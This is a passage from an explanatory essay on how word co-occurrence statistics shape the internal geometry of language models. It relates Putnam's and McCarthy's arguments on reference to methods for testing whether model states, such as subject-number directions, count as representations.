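Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, using 2.7 billion words of text. They compared the embeddings with the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". In both the embeddings and Gemma, the months formed the predicted circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, which are unevenly spaced, they calculated the predicted patterns numerically from a table in which co-occurrence depended only on distance. The strongest predicted patterns varied slowly across the map, and so did the strongest patterns in the embeddings, in Gemma, and in EmbeddingGemma, a related model that produces one vector for a whole text.

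Storan and colleagues repeated the months test on their smaller sample. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names.

The places where the fit fails are also informative. In the embeddings, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years don't follow the general rule. "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when working out the angle from which to view the months. "May" is similarly distorted in Gemma when the prompt is just the month's name. With the longer prompt, the distortion fades from layer to layer as the model uses the context to distinguish the month from the verb.

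Other patterns in Gemma have nothing to do with time or place. The model splits years into separate digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 produce similar activations. Its strongest pattern for US states separated two-token names, such as "New York" and "West Virginia", from the others, and the researchers excluded it from the comparison. The theory therefore accounts for part of the geometry in Gemma, and researchers have to know which part to examine.

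### Months that never meet

If the circle came only from how months co-occur with one another, deleting those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test of this as removing every sentence in which two months appear together. In practice, they edited the co-occurrence table, setting every pair of months to the co-occurrence predicted by chance, which makes M* zero for all of them. They did not retrain a language model on the reduced text, so the result concerns word embeddings only.

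In embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in calendar order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the values that the researchers had deleted.

This happens because the time of year affects how often many other words are used. "Ski" turns up more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. December and January can get similar vectors without ever appearing together, because they appear with the same winter words. To check this, the researchers made a small table from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no information about how months co-occur, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order.

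Karkada and colleagues turn this into a model with a latent variable, a quantity that nobody recorded but that influences the things they did record. Here it is the time of year, t. Each seasonal word has a peak time t<sub>i</sub>, and its probability rises near the peak and falls away from it:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big[1 + g(t - t_i)\big]$$

As a simplified example, suppose the year has only two halves, winter and summer. "Ski" and "December" are both 1.5 times as common as usual in winter text and half as common as usual in summer text, and have no other connection. Averaged over the year, they co-occur (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 times as often as they would by chance. "Ski" and "August", which has the opposite seasonal pattern, co-occur only 0.75 times as often. In the full model, the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the gap between their seasonal peaks. This is the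 symmetry that the first proof had to assume, and here it follows from the influence of the seasons.

The model also explains why the deletion had so little effect. The seasonal pattern runs through every seasonal word in the vocabulary, so its eigenvalue grows with the number of such words, but the deletion changes only the 144 cells that pair months with months. Short vectors keep only the strongest patterns in the table, and changing so few cells barely affects those. The model is an idealisation because it treats words as unconnected once the season is fixed, whereas "Christmas" and "Eve" are clearly connected beyond their shared season. But the experiment with ten seasonal words does not depend on that assumption and is the more convincing evidence.

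### From circles to family trees

Different regularities in co-occurrence counts produce different shapes. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart derive the arrangement of words in "is-a" relations (an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal). They took these relations from WordNet, a hand-built database in which general terms branch into more specific ones. Words closer together on these branches co-occur more often. For example, "tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism".

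In another invented table of four words, "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" each score 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the other word on their branch and 0.1 with words on the other branch. Apart from the constant pattern, the strongest pattern has an eigenvalue of 1.3 and is positive for both animals and negative for both plants. The next two patterns both have an eigenvalue of 0.5. One separates "bird" from "fish", and the other separates "flower" from "tree". The broadest division therefore comes first and the finer ones follow, whereas in the seasons table the two strongest patterns after the constant one were tied and made a square.

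Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any regular branching tree, general words included, in which co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance along the branches. They found the predicted patterns in word embeddings for many small trees sampled from WordNet, and also in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token.

Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier explained this geometry by its usefulness. If the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus another vector at right angles to it, a model can switch from birds to fish without affecting whether it is writing about an animal. Nava and Wyart got nearly the same right angles from co-occurrence alone, and conclude that the arrangement "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". That conclusion holds for their embeddings, which the counts fully determine, but their evidence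 doesn't establish it for Gemma, because an arrangement driven by its usefulness would look the same if it also matched the counts.

### What carries over to transformers

The proofs apply to word embeddings, and nobody has derived a transformer's geometry in the same way. Karkada et al. and Nava and Wyart acknowledge this. However, researchers have found the predicted shape in transformers in a growing number of cases.

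Some researchers have also looked for a mechanism. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages a transformer's attention over a large body of text and finds that the average correlates strongly with word co-occurrence. This could be how co-occurrence statistics get into the internal states. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and found the months arranged in a circle in its weights. But they trained it to report which words had already appeared in a passage, which is much closer to counting co-occurrences than next-token prediction is.

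The maps better show how far pair statistics can go, because simple word vectors can be used for the same task. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found that word2vec often predicted the coordinates of cities and countries with less error than the language models of the time. Elan Barenholtz, in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place's name gave an R² between 0.50 and 0.59. Vectors trained on the words and links around each place's Wikipedia article reached 0.79, against about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. The median error was about 760 kilometres for Llama and 2,450 for the article vectors.

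Barenholtz also looked for the words that accounted for the result. Places further east had vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and places further west had vectors closer to the names of American universities. These clues indicate only a region. When he left out a whole continent, all of the probes, including those on Llama-2, did worse than guessing that continent's average coordinates. Most of the map a probe recovers therefore comes from sorting places by country and region, which word associations do fairly well. The comparison does not show whether Llama's greater precision comes from richer associations or from something else.

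The circle of weekdays may also not be a continuous scale of time. Engels and colleagues found evidence that it was: adding "very early" or "very late" to a weekday moved its vector towards the day before or the day after. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "It was 9 pm on Monday". The time of day turned a weekday's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" turned it about as much. When they moved a vector steadily round the circle in an early layer, the model's later states changed in seven steps. For weekdays, then, the model seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, which is what counts of seven separate words would be expected to produce.

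### Two readings of the map

People who accept all these results can still read them in two ways. On one reading, the map is a by-product of text. The derivation starts from a table of counts, and someone who had never heard of months could carry it out. The items do not have to name things in the way "January" does. Storan and colleagues applied the theory to 371 Bach chorales, counting which of the 24 major and minor chords come close together. The chords' vectors formed the predicted rings, including the circle of fifths that musicians use to show which keys are related. The kinks in the curve of years also fit this reading. They appear at the world wars because editors wrote so much about those years, even though they were as long as any others.

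On the other reading, the model picks up the structure of the world through text. People write about snow in both December and January because both are cold in much of the northern hemisphere. In the latent-variable model, the time of year produces the circle, and the word counts only pass it on to the embeddings. Similarly, *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) found that models arrange stars and constellations on something like a sphere. Storan and colleagues roughly recovered the stars' true positions from word counts in just four old astronomy books. Those books mention certain stars together because the stars are close together in the sky.

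An example that Gurnee and Tegmark cite can support either reading. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Middle-earth is fictional, so the layout matches no real land, which favors the first reading. But Tolkien drew maps as he wrote and made his characters' journeys fit them, so a supporter of the second reading can reply that the words still preserve a layout from outside the text.

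## Putnam on explaining speech without reference

The two readings of the map do not separate how the map got into the model from why it matches the world. In 1976 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, for human speakers, questions like these need separate explanations. He held that we can explain why people say what they say without mentioning what their words refer to, and that we need reference only to explain why speaking helps them get what they want. A defender of the thesis can start from his worked-out model of a speaker.

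### A speaker described without reference

In his lecture *Reference and Understanding*, Putnam took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that understanding a language consists in being able to use it. He restated the argument at the end of the same year in *Realism and Reason*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, where he described a speaker in terms of degrees of confirmation (Putnam, 1977).

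The term comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic. The degree of confirmation of a hypothesis h on evidence e is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis:

$$c(h, e) = \frac{m(h \wedge e)}{m(e)}$$

Here m is the weight that the speaker gives a sentence before any evidence. Suppose a woman is waiting for the 9:00 train. Beforehand, she gives a weight of 0.2 to "There is no train at 9:05", and 0.05 to that sentence combined with "The train is cancelled". If there is no train at 9:05, the degree of confirmation of "The train is cancelled" is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. An announcement of the cancellation might then raise it almost to 1.

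Rules of use connect these numbers with what she does. Once the number is high enough, she will say "It's cancelled" if someone asks, and her preferences determine whether she then looks for a taxi. We can describe all this by listing her sentences, the experiences that raise or lower their numbers, and her words and actions, without saying that her word "train" refers to trains.

The usual alternative is that she understands "The train is cancelled" because she knows what would make it true. Putnam agreed with the British philosopher Michael Dummett that this only postpones the problem, because we then have to say what that knowledge is. If it is another sentence in her head, she has to understand that one too. If it is a readiness to accept "The train is cancelled" on the right evidence, we are again describing use.

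Putnam thought we need truth and reference to explain why people who accept some sentences do better than people who accept others. The woman takes a taxi and gets to her meeting, while a man who believed the train was coming misses his. To explain the difference, we need a correspondence between words and things. "Train" applies to trains, "cancelled" applies to the ones that won't run, and people who act on true sentences usually get what they want. Putnam (1975) had made a similar argument about science, that it would be a miracle for a theory of curved space-time to predict events successfully if there were no curved space-time.

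Putnam held that a word's meaning depends on its reference as well as its use, and that social practices and actual samples of things fix the reference. He had defended this view with a thought experiment about a planet called Twin Earth. He wanted to describe only understanding, not meaning, without reference.

### Why a model prints "Paris" and why travellers arrive

Suppose a traveller needs a document from the French foreign ministry. She asks a text-only model for the capital of France, the model prints "Paris", and she takes a train there and finds the ministry.

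We can explain the printed word by describing the prompt, the weights and the vectors, whereas the explanation of the traveller's arrival includes the facts that "Paris" names a city, that the railway uses the name for the same city, and that the French government is there. If the government had moved to Lyon last week, the model would still have printed "Paris" for the same reasons, but the traveller would have found an empty building. We could not tell from the explanation of the printed word that anything had gone wrong.

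One arrival might be luck, so we also want to know why the model is usually right about capitals. People who lived in Paris, worked for its government, or looked up the capital wrote much of the relevant training text. Most of them got the capital right, and training fitted the model's probabilities to what they wrote. Putnam's two explanations are therefore cleanly separate only if we take the weights as given, because the model has these weights partly because the writers' sentences about Paris were true. Human raters strengthen this connection in later training when they prefer correct answers.

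Putnam's speaker also resembles a language model less closely than the mathematics suggests. Both use conditional probabilities, but the speaker's degrees of confirmation apply to sentences and depend on the evidence for them, while a model assigns probabilities to the next token based on what writers tend to put there. "Paris is the capital of France" and "The French capital is Paris" are equally well confirmed, but a model may give them very different probabilities. After "The frog turned into a", the token "prince" is quite probable, although no evidence supports the claim that frogs turn into princes.

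A more serious difference is that Putnam's speaker responds to things as well as words. She can accept "I see a cow" because there is a cow in front of her. A text-only model receives only sentences that people wrote after seeing cows. A defender of the distributional account can adopt Putnam's separation of the two explanations, but Putnam's account of use covers much more than the distribution of words.

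### Was Putnam a behaviourist?

An account that describes what people do with sentences, but not what the sentences are about, can sound behaviourist. Putnam had long before attacked the philosophical form of behaviourism, logical behaviourism, which held that all talk about mental events can be translated into talk about actual or potential behaviour. In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), a paper he first presented in 1961, he argued that even weaker versions of this doctrine are wrong.

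Putnam compared pain with disease. Polio normally causes certain symptoms, but having polio is not the same as having the symptoms. After scientists discovered the virus, doctors concluded that some patients with all the textbook symptoms had never had polio. In the same way, pain normally causes wincing and crying out, but a cause is not a logical construction out of its effects. Putnam then imagined "super-spartans", who suppress every sign of pain and mention it only in pleasant, even voices. After many generations, some of them refuse even to admit that they know what pain is. Nobody could detect their pain from behaviour alone, but scientists might detect it by examining their brains.

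Likewise, two systems could produce the same text and still differ internally, so we can't tell whether a language model has representations from its outputs alone.

In a note to the paper, Putnam outlined his alternative, which became known as functionalism. It defines a state such as pain or preference by its place in a system's functional organisation, for example an inductive logic or a rational preference function. The same organisation could exist in a brain or a machine, and could lead to almost any behaviour depending on the circumstances. The speaker Putnam described in 1976 fits this approach. Two people on the platform might both stand silent, although one is almost certain that the train is cancelled and the other has no idea. Sankey reports in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect* that Putnam thought only a verificationist account of understanding, one based on how speakers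 check sentences, was compatible with functionalism.

Functionalism resembles structural accounts in that it identifies states by their relations to other states. In *Models and Reality* (1980), Putnam also accepted that in science we usually test whole theories, so the support for one sentence depends on many others. But he used his model-theoretic argument to deny that a system of internal relations could settle what its words refer to. He also refused to base his account, as some earlier empiricists had, on reports of raw sensation that needed no further explanation. Like Bloomfield and the behaviourists, he tried to describe how people use language without mentioning what their words are about, but he did not share their suspicion of inner states.

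### Representation returns with success

Putnam wrote that speakers succeed because they mirror their environment by "constructing a symbolic representation" of it. This makes his account of success hard to use in support of a view that does without representation.

We could take this to mean that representation belongs only to the explanation of success. We can describe how the woman on the platform comes to speak in terms of her sentences, their degrees of confirmation and her rules. We describe her sentences as representations when we add that they correspond to trains and timetables, and that this correspondence is why she gets to her meetings. This fits the strict definition, under which a representation must be capable of being wrong, because being wrong is a matter of truth and Putnam had kept truth out of his account of what goes on in speakers' heads.

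But we could also take him to mean that speakers have to build the representation in order to speak as they do. The representation would then help produce their speech, even if we could describe the process without saying what is represented. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam discussed psychologists who treat the brain as a computer that constructs a representation of the world in an internal language, "mentalese". He objected that a program for using mentalese refers only to what is inside the computer, so it is unclear how mentalese could describe anything outside. This objection is about reference, and he did not offer it as a reason to think that the brain contains no representation. His account of how speech is produced therefore avoids reference but does not clearly avoid representation.

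A language model's success could also depend on representations in someone else. A traveller who reads in a printed encyclopaedia that Paris is the capital of France can use that fact to reach the capital. The encyclopaedia has no internal states that stand for France, but it is reliable because its authors had them. A text-only model might succeed in the same way when it repeats an answer that thousands of people have written down. This explanation is weaker when the answer is new. If a model were reliably right about which of two villages lies further north, for pairs that no text had compared, we would have to look for something inside the model that combined the scattered information correctly.

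Putnam himself held that even consistent success does not show exactly what a speaker's words refer to. He discussed this in a late essay on common-sense realism, translated from English into Polish as *Argument teoriomodelowy a poszukiwanie realizmu zdroworozsądkowego* (Putnam 2011). The philosopher Igor Douven had imagined a strange interpretation of our language on which "If you want to survive, stay away from tigers" means "If you want company, buy a pet". Douven argued that both sentences are true but only the first would help anyone survive. Putnam replied that the strange interpretation changes only what the words refer to. The person who has the belief thinks and acts exactly as before, so she still runs from the tiger. If that reply is right, success requires some correspondence between words and things, but more than one correspondence would do. The traveller's case seems less mysterious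 because we describe it in our own language, in which "Paris" refers to Paris. In 1977 Putnam thought this was all the reference we needed, since "'Cow' refers to cows" is trivially true for anyone who already understands "cow".

### Why Putnam changed his mind

Putnam later rejected verificationist semantics, but he never came to think the model-theoretic argument was fallacious. He decided that he and his critics had shared a mistaken assumption about perception.

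In his work of the 1970s and early 1980s, Putnam held that a good theory had to predict how things would seem to an observer. If a theory implied "Hilary Putnam sees a cow", for example, it should normally seem to Putnam that he saw one. At a conference in Madrid, the physicist César Gómez suggested that this requirement relied on a picture inherited from Descartes, in which we perceive only items inside our own minds. Putnam recalls that he disagreed at the time and took several years to accept the point. In lectures in 1994 he defended common-sense realism, the view that people perceive cows themselves. On Sankey's reading, Putnam's intellectual autobiography appears to date his change of view earlier, to around the time of a conference in St Andrews in 1990.

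This change undermines the original description of the speaker. If a farmer uses "cow" as he does partly because he sees cows, and seeing cows is not just having cow-like impressions, then an account of how he uses the word has to mention cows. We can no longer explain his speech solely by what goes on in his head, mentioning cows only to explain why his farm does well.

Putnam's reason for abandoning the theory applies less easily to a text-only model. People may perceive cows directly, but the model receives only tokens. Its contact with cows passes through an interface of symbols, much as the picture Putnam rejected supposed for human minds. A description of use that leaves out reference might therefore fit a text-only model better than it fits a person.

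### The ant and the talking machine

While he still held the verificationist theory, Putnam published an influential argument about machines that can only converse. "Brains in a vat", the first chapter of his book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), begins with an ant crawling on sand. By chance, its track looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and does not intend to draw him, so Putnam concluded that the track does not depict him. If the ant had accidentally traced the letters of Churchill's name, they would not have referred to him either.

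Putnam extended the point to what goes on in the mind. *Internal realism* (2025), a university handout on the argument, describes his example of people on a planet without trees who come across a likeness of a tree. They can form a mental image exactly like ours, but Putnam denied that it would be an image of a tree. A man who doesn't know Japanese might also produce Japanese sentences under hypnosis and feel that he understands them when he doesn't. On this view, no word or image refers to something by its own nature. Reference also requires the right causal history and a user with the right dispositions. By the same reasoning, an arrangement of vectors does not represent Europe just because it looks like a map of Europe.

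The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls the causal part of this requirement a "causal constraint". A word refers to a thing only if the right kind of causal link connects them. Most of the argument about machines is over which links qualify.

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing machines by typed conversation, with a judge trying to tell the machine from a person. Putnam adapted this into what he called the Turing Test for Reference, in which the judge tries to find out whether the other party's words refer to the same things as her own. Putnam thought this would be an excellent test in practice, but a machine could in principle pass it without referring to anything.

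Putnam's machine has no sense organs and cannot act. It only produces sentences in reply to other sentences. People have what he called language entry rules, which lead from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and language exit rules, which lead from a decision such as "I'm going to buy some apples" to a trip to the shop. If someone connected two of the machines, they could go on discussing apples even after the rest of the world had disappeared. Putnam concluded that their conversation was only "syntactic play" and resembled intelligent talk in the way the ant's track resembled Churchill.

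The ant example is convincing, but it depends on coincidence, since the ant could have left the same track if Churchill had never lived. Putnam acknowledged that he couldn't say quite the same of the machine, because its programmers had seen apples and would presumably have written a different program in a world without them. A language model depends more strongly on the world, since if Paris had had a different history, people would have written different sentences about it and training would have produced different weights. The ant example therefore shows that resemblance is not enough for reference, but not that a model's sentences have only resemblance.

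The claim about exit rules has trouble accounting for people who can't act. *Internal realism* suggests that the machine's failure would become obvious when someone said "Fetch me the cabbage!", and compares this to a cruel joke on an invalid. But a paralysed man who can't fetch a cabbage can still talk about one. Putnam could reply that the man still sees cabbages, but then his argument would depend mostly on entry rules. We don't need an entry rule for every word either, since we can talk about Socrates even though nobody alive has ever seen him.

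Putnam's dismissal of the programmers is the weakest step in his argument. He thought that the link from apples to the machine through its programmers was too weak for reference, partly because the machine would carry on unchanged if apples ceased to exist. *Internal realism* objects that, by the same logic, we couldn't talk about the dead, or about people and places we have never encountered. Putnam's own work supports this objection, since he and the philosopher Saul Kripke had argued that people can refer through a historical chain of earlier uses. Putnam wrote in *Models and Reality* that speakers must intend to preserve a term's reference and to cooperate with others in fixing it. So a long or indirect connection does not by itself prevent reference. The machine may lack these intentions, but its lack of eyes and hands does not prove that it does.

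The two machines raise the same difficulty. Suppose two historians are discussing a village in a sealed library when an earthquake destroys the village overnight. In the morning they are still referring to the village. They differ from the machines in that they would learn of the earthquake when they came out. A language model with fixed weights has no comparable way to find out by itself, but developers train later models on newer text, which will include reports of the earthquake. The whole process of writing and retraining is therefore sensitive to what happens to the village, even without any single model being so.

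*Internal realism* proposes a better version of the thought experiment, in which the machines talk in the same way but cabbages and kings never existed. It seems right that their words would not refer to cabbages. But this supports the view that a machine's history matters to what its words refer to, and existing language models were trained on sentences written by people who had encountered cabbages.

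Making reference depend so heavily on causes that a speaker may know nothing about also creates a problem. *Brains in a Vat*, a critique that shares the chapter's title, argues that Putnam's account, together with other assumptions he makes, implies that we cannot know what we mean or think, and that fixing this would undermine his argument for the causal theory.

### McCarthy's reply

The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote to Putnam in April 1979 after hearing him present an early version of this material. McCarthy mentioned a likeness between the ant's track and President Carter, and he was not convinced that reference posed a real problem.

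He pointed out that the track resembles Carter, and that we can study this relation without asking about anyone's intentions. A theory of it would predict when people would see a picture in a cloud, an ink blot or a rock formation. For words, he proposed asking what a symbol represents within a particular system of representation, which people or machines might use. He doubted that there was a single true concept of representation.

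One of McCarthy's arguments came from code-breaking. A short coded message can have many solutions. If each letter stands for another, "XQZ" could be "cat", "dog" or hundreds of other words. But McCarthy knew of no long coded message with two different readings, provided that the key was much shorter than the message. He inferred that small examples like the ant are misleading, because it takes a lot of data to make an interpretation unique. Putnam had mentioned something that could represent either prime numbers or apple trees, but McCarthy doubted that any non-trivial example existed.

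A language model's output is much more like a long cipher than a single track in the sand. Nobody could use a short, simple key to consistently read billions of words a model writes about geography as remarks about prime numbers. This is a good reply to the claim that the output is open to every interpretation. But a code-breaker recovers sentences in a language that people already understand, so code-breaking shows how we should read the model's sentences but not whether the model itself refers to anything.

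Putnam had used similar reasoning in *Brains and Behavior*. He imagined scientists discovering waves from human brains and finding a simple way to decode them into English. The scientists then find that the same method works on people who deny having pain. Putnam argued that not just anything could cause waves that decode into coherent English, so the scientists could reasonably conclude that these people were in pain. But the scientists had first checked the method on ordinary people, whose decoded waves matched what they were thinking. We cannot check a reading of a language model's states this way, because there are no language models whose thoughts we already know.

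McCarthy also rejected the idea that intelligent programs must construct their world out of inputs and outputs. He wanted a program to accept a name as standing for an unknown object that it might learn more about later. His example was a child who hears a poem about a lion and a unicorn fighting for the crown, and only later realises that lions are real and unicorns are mythical. If this is possible, entry rules need not come before reference. The child can use "lion" before seeing one, although she has already seen many other things.

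### When the model can see and act

Many current models take photographs as input, and many can operate other software. Putnam's conversational machine is no longer a good description of them.

A model that receives a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and prints "This is the Eiffel Tower" has something close to an entry rule. The tower reflected the light that produced the image, and the image affected what the model printed. This connection is more direct than one that runs through programmers' memories. The model can mistake a replica, such as the one in Las Vegas, for the real tower, but people make the same mistake.

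Exit rules are harder to judge, because a model usually acts by producing more text. To buy a train ticket, it prints a command that a booking system carries out. But a woman who orders a ticket by telephone also only speaks, and we still say she bought one. It matters more whether the model responds to the result. If the system replies that the line is closed and the model chooses another route, its output depends on the present state of the railway. This answers at least part of Putnam's objection that the machine would carry on unchanged whatever happened to the things it talked about.

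These additions still don't guarantee reference. Putnam's chapter describes brains in a vat, attached since birth to a computer that feeds them a convincing illusion. They seem to see trees and walk towards them, so they have something like entry and exit rules. But Putnam denied that their word "tree" refers to real trees, because no real tree has ever affected how they use it. As Sankey explains, the brains' word "vat" refers at most to vats "in the image". A model trained only in a simulated kitchen would be in a similar position, and its "cup" might refer to simulated cups if it referred to anything. A model that receives pictures of real kitchens is better placed to refer to real cups.

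If a model can refer to things when it has camera input, it may also be able to refer to them without it, as a person can refer to Paris with her eyes shut. If a model learned to connect "Paris" with photographs of the city during training, that connection may still affect its answers to text-only prompts.

Tools also change what we have to explain. When a text-only model prints "Paris", the traveller makes the journey herself, so we can explain her success by the words on the screen and what she does with them. A model that uses tools to plan the trip, book the train and correct its own mistakes has successes of its own. In 1977 Putnam explained successes of that kind by saying that speakers construct a representation of their environment.

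## How to test whether an internal state represents something

Putnam said that successful speakers construct a representation of their environment. To test whether a language model does so, we need a standard for what counts as a representation, and the one machine learning researchers usually use is too low. In 2017 the philosopher William Ramsey complained that researchers apply the word to practically anything on the causal path between a network's input and its output. He wrote that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". By that standard, the vector at "France" is a representation because changing it changes the answer. The pasted-vector experiment already showed this effect, so calling the vector a representation would add no information.

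### Stricter conditions

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, answers Ramsey's complaint with four conditions. A state inside a system represents a feature if:

- the state carries information about the feature;
- the system is able to use that information;
- using it enables robust behaviour towards the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances;
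- the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient, but not that each one is necessary.

The first condition uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(R, Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

Here R is the state, Z is the feature, and H is entropy, or average uncertainty, in bits. Suppose half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones. Before looking inside the model, we have one bit of uncertainty about whether a subject is singular or plural. If a state lets us guess correctly 90% of the time for both kinds of subject, about 0.47 bits remain, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about the subject's number.

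Almost everything carries information about something. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. A driver who navigates by the map uses only the information about the streets, and if she mops up spilled milk with it, she uses neither kind of information. Yetman's other conditions exclude information that isn't used, such as the information about the ink, and uses that don't rely on the information, such as mopping up milk.

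Millière and Buckner find two main conditions in the philosophical literature, information and use, which largely overlap with Yetman's four. But they argue that these conditions don't allow for error. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do. If the state stands for whatever triggers it, it stands for "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. Theories of representation usually allow for mistakes by adding that the state has a function, such as detecting flies, which it acquired through evolution or learning. The state is then in error when a bee triggers it.

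The philosopher Jacqueline Harding makes the possibility of error an explicit criterion for representation, because correct representations should explain success and incorrect ones failure. Yetman rejects the criterion, replying that a driver who consistently reads an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and that a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well as long as she stays on them.

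These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together. They do not show that something can be a representation without being able to be wrong, and the second map is wrong about the side streets. Yetman's other objection, that knowledge represents the world but cannot be false, is better. But the brain state behind someone's knowledge that her keys are on the table could have been the same if her son had moved them, and she would then have been wrong. It therefore seems reasonable to keep the possibility of error as a condition for representation, which means that experimenters have to show more than Yetman requires.

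### One test in full: the number of the subject

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer to it. Researchers test a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is" after beginnings like these:

| Beginning | Correct verb | Verb that matches the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are |
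| The key to the cabinets | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |

A model that gets all four right is not matching the verb to the nearest noun, but it could be matching it to the first noun. That rule works here but fails on "Behind the keys, the cabinet". As with Putnam's super-spartans, we cannot tell from behaviour alone what is happening inside, so Millière and Buckner describe a series of tests on the model's internal states.

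**Training a probe.** The experimenter records the vector at the last token of many such beginnings, since the model predicts the verb from that position. She labels each vector as singular or plural to match the subject, trains a probe to predict the label, and tests it on new sentences. All four patterns in the table should be equally common, or the probe could succeed by using the number of "cabinet" instead. A good score shows that some information about the subject's number reached this position.

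A probe's success is weak evidence that a model represents a linguistic property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a model's vectors contain exactly as much information about such a property as the original sentence, under the mild assumption that different sentences always produce different vectors. Computing the vectors cannot add information about the sentence, and under this assumption it loses none. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore compute for itself whether the subject is singular or plural, much as a linguist could work it out from the sentence.

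Researchers usually guard against this by using very simple probes. Yetman compares the probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, so can an adult. Likewise, if a simple probe can read the number from a vector, so can the much more complex network. But the network may not do so. In the experiment with Dallas, for example, "Texas" was readable at the position where the answer formed, but the model did not use it there.

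**Remove the information.** The next step is to delete the number information and see whether agreement fails. In one common method, the probe supplies a direction d, of length one, along which singular and plural subjects differ. The experimenter subtracts the part of each vector v that lies along it:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot d)\,d$$

If v is (2, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, so v′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d. Other directions may still carry the same information, so she trains a new probe on the edited vectors, removes the direction it finds, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing information about grammatical number directly impaired a model's subject–verb agreement.

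A result like this rules out the possibility that the information was present but unused, provided that the edit did not simply damage the model. The edited model should still produce a verb, but not reliably in the correct number. Harding also recommends checking that probes for other features, such as tense, give the same readings as before.

If agreement survives when the information is removed from a state, that state may still have contributed to it. Yetman imagines a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Preventing only one of them would not have saved the house. Hochman and colleagues found when they traced how models retrieve facts that models often have this kind of redundancy. Experimenters may therefore have to remove the information from several places at once.

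Reversing grammatical number in a model's internal state is more informative than deleting it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses the prompt "I ate these", after which "apples" should be more probable than "apple". If changing the state from plural to singular makes "apple" more probable, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because damage would not normally favour that word.

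The last steps test whether the internal state is wrong when the model makes a mistake. Suppose a model chooses "are" instead of "is" for 100 out of 1,000 beginnings like "The key to the cabinets", and the experimenter runs the probe on all 1,000. If the probe reads "plural" in 90 of the 100 mistakes but in only 45 of the 900 correct cases, the mistakes are associated with an incorrect state. If it reads "singular" in most of the mistakes, the state was correct in those cases and something else caused the wrong verb.

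She then shifts the state to singular in the 90 mistakes where it was plural, and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model now outputs "is", the plural state caused the wrong verb. The same shift should make little difference to the other ten mistakes, where the state was already singular.

Millière and Buckner propose these last two steps as a method and don't report results from them. They would treat success as evidence of misrepresentation that could be overturned. As with the frog, we could say that the state stands for "plural subject or plural noun nearby", in which case it was never wrong. To call it wrong, we need a theory of what fixes its content. On one candidate theory, the state stands for a plural subject because training kept it for helping the model choose correct verbs, and the correct verb depends on the subject, not the noun nearby.

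Someone who wants to explain outputs by word patterns alone could accept every step and say only that one value of the vector leads to "is" and another to "are". The case for representation is stronger if the state does more than choose the verb. Yetman makes a related objection to Harding's criteria, which apply to one task at a time. Someone's map of Toronto helps explain how she gets between any two points in the city. Similarly, if correcting the number also changed a later "they" to "it", a single claim about the state would explain both changes. Even then, the model would have represented only a feature of a sentence, not any keys.

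### Othello-GPT

Experimenters cannot fully specify the world that text describes, so they cannot easily check whether a model has represented it correctly. A board game avoids this problem. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which may have changed many times since the players put them down.

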